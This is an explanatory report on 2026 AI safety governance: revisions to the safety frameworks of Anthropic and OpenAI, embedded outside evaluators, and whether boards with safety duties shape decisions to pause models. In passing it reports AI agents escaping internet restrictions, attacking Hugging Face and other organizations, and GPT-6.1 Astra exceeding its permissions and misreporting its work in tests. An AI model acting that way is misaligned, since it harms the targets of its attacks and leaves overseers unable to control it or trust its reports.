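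Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments", though it also says that falling short would "reflect poorly", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Anthropic has met some of these goals early. One was to build, by January 2027, a method of attacking its own biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on October 6, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to hold back a product. The example shows that a public target can lead a company to do safety work, which is easier than getting it to give up revenue.

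### OpenAI reaches a level it had not written rules for

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI ranks the most dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. It described safeguards for models with High capabilities but none for those with Critical ones, and said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. It also promised to review the framework at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not revised it for 17 months.

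On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update its safety framework because of the Hugging Face attack and a preliminary finding that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Ten days later, it restarted its largest training run. By early September, OpenAI had formally rated Astra Critical and planned to release the model soon, but it still had not published the updated framework.

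OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra and took precautions that included isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and monitoring. The campaign accepts the pause as evidence that the framework still influences decisions, but it objects that OpenAI improvised precautions the framework was supposed to settle in advance. People who choose safeguards when a finished model is waiting already know how much each one will delay the launch.

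The missing rules also make it hard to test OpenAI's most important promise, which was to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level. OpenAI could properly resume work on Astra only if the new safeguards were good enough, and it had published no standard for judging that.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the promise to stop development at the Critical level. The older framework provides for outside testing, but in the new one OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The new document does not make OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or has sufficient safeguards. It mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally,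 although the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the narrower of the two documents, while the broader one is voluntary. OpenAI published the narrower document three months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a release that critics said violated the law. The timing is consistent with an attempt to reduce legal risk but does not prove it.

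Anthropic had done much the same in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to do this and that the document contains no binding rules on models used internally.

The best argument for two documents is that a company with only one would probably publish the weaker version, to avoid fines for missing an ambitious goal. With two, the public can at least see the ambitious version. But a law meant to make companies keep their promises then gives them a reason to move the most demanding promises into a document the law may not cover. A director who asks only whether the company is complying with its legal framework could get a truthful yes even if the company is breaking its stricter policy.

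### The promise to let evaluators in

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Such evaluators could check a company's conduct as well as its published policies, whereas the scoring studies cover only the policies.

Anthropic announced 33 days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16.

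| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Internal access | Broadly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data and systems for each agreed task; no access to the internal messaging system, Slack |
| Talking to employees | As freely as with a colleague, apart from customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance |
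| Publishing | No prior approval; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories | Varies; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Basis | Company announcement; press reports | Statements by the company and its evaluators; press reports |

Anthropic gives METR more rights than its other evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. In the 2025 study, all twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so METR's terms are a real advance, at least on paper.

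A company can still withhold much of the evidence behind an outside assessment, as METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies accelerate. He also said the assessment had begun well before the embedded program and was separate from it, so it should not count as a result of the September pledge.

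OpenAI delivered much less than Altman had promised. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR will examine misbehavior in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

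These are useful projects by credible organizations, as thezvi accepts, but none is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The Hugging Face attack would give a director of the OpenAI Foundation particular reason to want that check.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI fired him. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support him on the main point, since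 an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to most colleagues.

### Revision or retreat?

A company can have good reasons to change a safety policy, because nobody in 2023 could foresee exactly what models would do in 2026. Four signs help to distinguish an honest revision from a retreat:

1. **Notice:** the company announces the change before it takes effect, while people can still object.
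2. **Reasons:** it publishes an explanation specific enough for others to dispute.
3. **Timing:** it changes the rule well before the rule would hold up a particular model or decision.
4. **Approval:** someone who does not gain from a weaker rule agrees to the change.

xAI's framework shows why timing matters. xAI included specific danger thresholds in a draft, and Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In August xAI published the final framework without them. It broke no final promise, but it removed the thresholds just after they would have mattered.

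| Sign | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's rules for Critical models | OpenAI's outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None: Anthropic announced it on the day it took effect | Yes: OpenAI promised an update on August 18 | None: OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge |
| Reasons | Detailed | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | A lack of standards, and the need for security and confidentiality |
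| Timing | Before any model reached the higher levels, by Anthropic's account | After Astra had approached the Critical level | When OpenAI had to deliver |
| Approval | The board, after consulting the Trust, under the company's rules | None known | None known |
| Basis | Company policies and announcement | Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI | thezvi; OpenAI's statement in the WXPR report |

Version 3.0 does best on reasons and timing, and Anthropic deserves credit for openly admitting that it was giving something up. But a promise to pause doesn't constrain a developer until a model comes close to the threshold, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected the promise to become too burdensome to keep, so the change is best described as an honest retreat. OpenAI's August announcement was a revision in the right direction but came too late to serve its purpose. Its evaluator program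 looks most like an unacknowledged retreat, though OpenAI could still reverse it, because the first agreements are short and Transluce may return in 2027 with broader access.

The evaluator pledges also began as statements by two chief executives, so their boards can narrow them without changing any written policy. On November 30 Amodei called for a law requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under such a law, a company could no longer decide alone how much its evaluators see.

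## Do companies with safety duties on the board act differently from those without?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work or held back a model for safety reasons in 2026. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) are a useful comparison because none of them has mission guardians or a legal duty to balance safety against profit. Meta says it delayed a product for months, and Alphabet's Google restricted access to its newest model, so the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are not good evidence that their unusual boards make a difference.

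### How the ordinary boards oversee AI

The boards of Microsoft and Alphabet treat AI as one risk among many. Microsoft leaves it to an existing committee, and Alphabet's board refused in 2024 to name AI in a committee's charter. A year later, Reuters reported that Alphabet had settled a stockholder lawsuit over its antitrust problems, partly by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. The settlement was not about AI, but it changed the board's committees, which a stockholder vote could not do.

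An ordinary board could set up an AI safety committee or tie executives' pay to AI safety without changing the company's charter. Meta's board has a similar committee for privacy, made up of independent directors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, required it in 2019 when it fined the company $5 billion. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security in 2024, after a government review criticized the company's security.

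Board committees have less influence where a founder controls the votes. Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes as of 2025, so a director who loses his support can lose the seat. A founder with that much power can accept an expensive delay without fearing investors, or ignore a worried director. Anthropic's founders also control most of the general vote, so founder control exists both at companies with safety duties and at those without, and it may explain some of the behavior of both.

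xAI is the only one of the six developers that has given up a duty of this kind. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report, which is more than Delaware asks of a PBC. xAI ended this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

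Comparing xAI's conduct before and after it dropped the duty reveals little about whether the duty mattered. The company was little more than a year old at the time and had not yet published a safety framework, so outsiders have almost nothing from the earlier period to compare.

### Meta's settlement over children's safety

Meta resisted stockholder proposals on children's safety for years. In August 2026, days into a civil trial, it settled a lawsuit by nearly every US state and territory (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*). The states alleged that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, knew the risks and hid them from the public. Meta denied the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true.

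Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to TPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Reuters put the total at up to $18 billion. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also accept an independent auditor who can speak directly to the attorneys general.

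The stockholders had warned of a danger that later became very expensive, so the case supports the view that ordinary boards can dismiss such warnings for too long. It is weaker evidence that a safety duty would have helped, because the directors of a public benefit corporation could lawfully have balanced the interests in the same way. Zuckerberg also held most of the votes, so a stockholder proposal would have failed without his support under either legal form.

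The payment may also be too small to worry another board. It averages at most $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The limits on young people's use could cost more, but some terms depend on what competitors do. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the two-hour limit falls to one hour and Meta pays more. The attorneys general thus made some allowance for less careful rivals, the problem Anthropic cited when it gave up its promise to pause.

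Meta stockholders sought $8 billion personally from Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers, accusing them of failing in their duty to oversee the company's handling of privacy. The defendants denied the claim and settled on the second day of the trial for $190 million, about 2% of that sum, according to Newsmax's *Zuckerberg, Meta Board Reach $190M Privacy Settlement* (2025). Insurers often pay such settlements. The stockholders could cite privacy rules and a record fine, while stockholders suing over an AI disaster might have nothing similar to cite.

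Reed Hastings, a former Facebook director who was due to testify in that trial, now sits on Anthropic's board because the Trust chose him. Both kinds of company recruit directors from the same small group of well-known executives, so a different legal form doesn't guarantee directors with a different outlook.

### The costly safety decisions of 2026

No board is publicly known to have played a part in any of the decisions below, though Gadinis credited agreement between the Trust and the founders with helping to delay Claude Mythos. Zuckerberg and Amodei are directors as well as chief executives, but neither attributed his company's delay to a board decision.

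| Decision | Date and length | Stated reason | Who announced it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos | From April; a model of the same class with more safeguards went on general release on June 9 | Its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses | The company, and later its securities filing | About two months of general sales |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | August 7; release began in early September | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | The company | Unknown, since no release date was public |
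| OpenAI pauses some training | Announced August 18; two weeks, with the largest run on hold until August 28 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | The company | Delayed research |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Announced August 31; several weeks | To improve alignment and security | The company | Slower training and testing |
| Meta delays Muse | Disclosed September 15; "several months" | Safety and security | Zuckerberg, on X | Months of lost use and revenue |
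| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model reached the internet | The company | 11 days of training |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28; no new date | It exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | An October launch |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon | September 30; length unclear | Unclear | The company | Some early sales |
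| Anthropic postpones its next model's pretraining | Announced November 30; at least six weeks | Alignment and protection of the weights | Amodei, after a disclosure in the securities filing | A later model |

Some of these decisions are better evidence of sacrifice than others. Anthropic described its August halt in its own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and no outsider is known to have measured how much the company gave up. 9to5Google reported the restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon, but companies also limit early access when they are short of computing power or want a few customers to find faults first.

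The Muse delay is hard to check because Zuckerberg disclosed it afterwards and gave no original launch date. Press accounts also differ on what Muse is. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced model. Zuckerberg used the delay as his main example when arguing that each developer could set its own safe pace without asking the others to slow down first.

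OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives more detail about the August pause. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These are the company's own figures, but the pause is specific enough that many employees would know if OpenAI had invented it.

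OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company changing its plans. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. It dropped the launch on the day Anthropic released a competing model, and planned to use GPT-6.1 as a base for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product.

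### Why six companies are not enough

Four of the six developers held something back: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and, on a generous count, Google. Both companies with mission guardians are among the four. If board structure had no effect and the two companies with guardians were a random pair from the six, both would be among the four 40% of the time, because 6 of the 15 possible pairs fall entirely within that group.

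Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed models and none of the other four companies had, that would prove little. The probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 15, or about 7%, and researchers commonly ask for less than 5%. No simple yes-or-no comparison of two companies with four can meet that standard.

OpenAI and Anthropic account for seven of the nine decisions, but counting decisions doesn't solve the problem. The same executives made OpenAI's four decisions within eight weeks, and the agents' escapes prompted at least two of them, so they are not four independent tests. The two companies also make the most capable AI systems, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), and a developer with more dangerous models has more reasons to pause. Both companies also publicize their caution, and the count leaves out any delay that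 a company keeps quiet.

The order of events also suggests that the boards did not drive these decisions. OpenAI paused training in August and September after escapes by its agents, and Anthropic's August halt came a month after it disclosed that Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. Directors with a duty to put safety first would ideally have acted before the harm. The best counterexample is Mythos, which Anthropic restricted in April because of what the model could do.

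The slowdown on Astra also followed test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. This is the strongest sign in the table that a written commitment affected a decision. But the commitment was a company policy, which any ordinary corporation can adopt, as Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have done. The case is therefore better evidence for the effect of safety frameworks than for the effect of boards with safety duties.

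### Other reasons to wait

In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions and that developers "face significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said that delaying Muse's launch was right "for people and for us". These reasons for caution don't depend on a mission. By this reasoning, an ordinary board needs no special duty, because safety is already in the company's interest.

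The customer explanation fits the paused release of GPT-6.1 Astra particularly well. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. A business that lets an agent edit its software would reject such a product even if nobody there worried about risks to humanity. The explanation fits the training pauses less well, because customers were not yet using those models.

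Fear of lawsuits could explain both. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable. Withholding a model voluntarily could help OpenAI argue that such an order was unnecessary. The timing is suggestive, but no evidence shows that the lawsuit affected the decision.

Staff were more directly involved. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Earlier that month, lawmakers of both parties had responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and his warning that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In 2023, OpenAI's employees had forced the board to take back the company's chief executive. If staff can also stop a launch, they may influence safety more than directors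 do, though that influence can either improve safety or weaken it.

Government attention is a plausible cause of OpenAI's decision in August and a more doubtful one in September. In June, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release for security reasons, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. OpenAI told the White House in advance about the Astra delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax". Caution was therefore unlikely to please him. But a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and senators might have been harder on a company that had just launched a model with known faults.

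The effect of board structure is hardest to separate from that of executives' own beliefs, because those beliefs may have produced both the structure and the company's decisions. Anthropic's founders created the Trust because they already feared what AI might do, and people with those fears might delay a dangerous model under any legal form. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until 2027 because of safety concerns. Saying so was expensive, which suggests he meant it, but OpenAI also had ordinary financial reasons to wait, since it was under investigation after its agents had attacked other organizations.

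### Power that works without being used

Defenders of mission guardians can reply that a strong board's influence would be hard to see from outside. Executives who expect the SSC to reject a model will fix or withdraw it themselves. On this view, Jain's announcement is what outsiders would see if the committee's power worked well.

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. The committee's view could therefore shape a recommendation long before the company announces a decision.

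The public record has also been misleading before. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders learned that the committee had requested two delays only six months later, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Until then, a table like the one above would have recorded no known use of the committee's power.

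The claim that a board with safety duties affects a company's decisions needs a prediction that could turn out to be false. If a veto is taken as proof that the board matters, and the absence of a veto as proof that executives fear one, then neither outcome could count against the claim.

If the SSC affects OpenAI's decisions, OpenAI should be more careful where it expects the committee to look. The committee can refuse a release, but no public document shows that it has to approve each internal test. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 before a release, while its staff let risky tests continue until agents attacked Hugging Face. Both events fit the prediction. But customers, journalists and courts also look more closely at released products than at internal tests, so a company without such a committee might show the same difference. Comparing OpenAI with Google or Meta would help test whether the committee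 matters, if all three published their internal incidents in the same form.

The September incident gives reason to doubt that OpenAI's staff always act as if someone were checking. In August, OpenAI said its teams should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. On September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert 15 minutes after a model got around its internet restrictions, but staff took about two and a half hours after that to stop the training run, according to Mint. If it was a highest-priority alert, they missed OpenAI's deadline by about two hours.

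Anticipation can also weaken a board, because a director who expects to lose may never raise an objection. OpenAI's directors know that most of their predecessors lost their seats within days of dismissing Altman, and Meta's directors know how Zuckerberg will vote. Outsiders could not tell whether a director stayed silent because she expected to lose or because the company had already fixed the problem.
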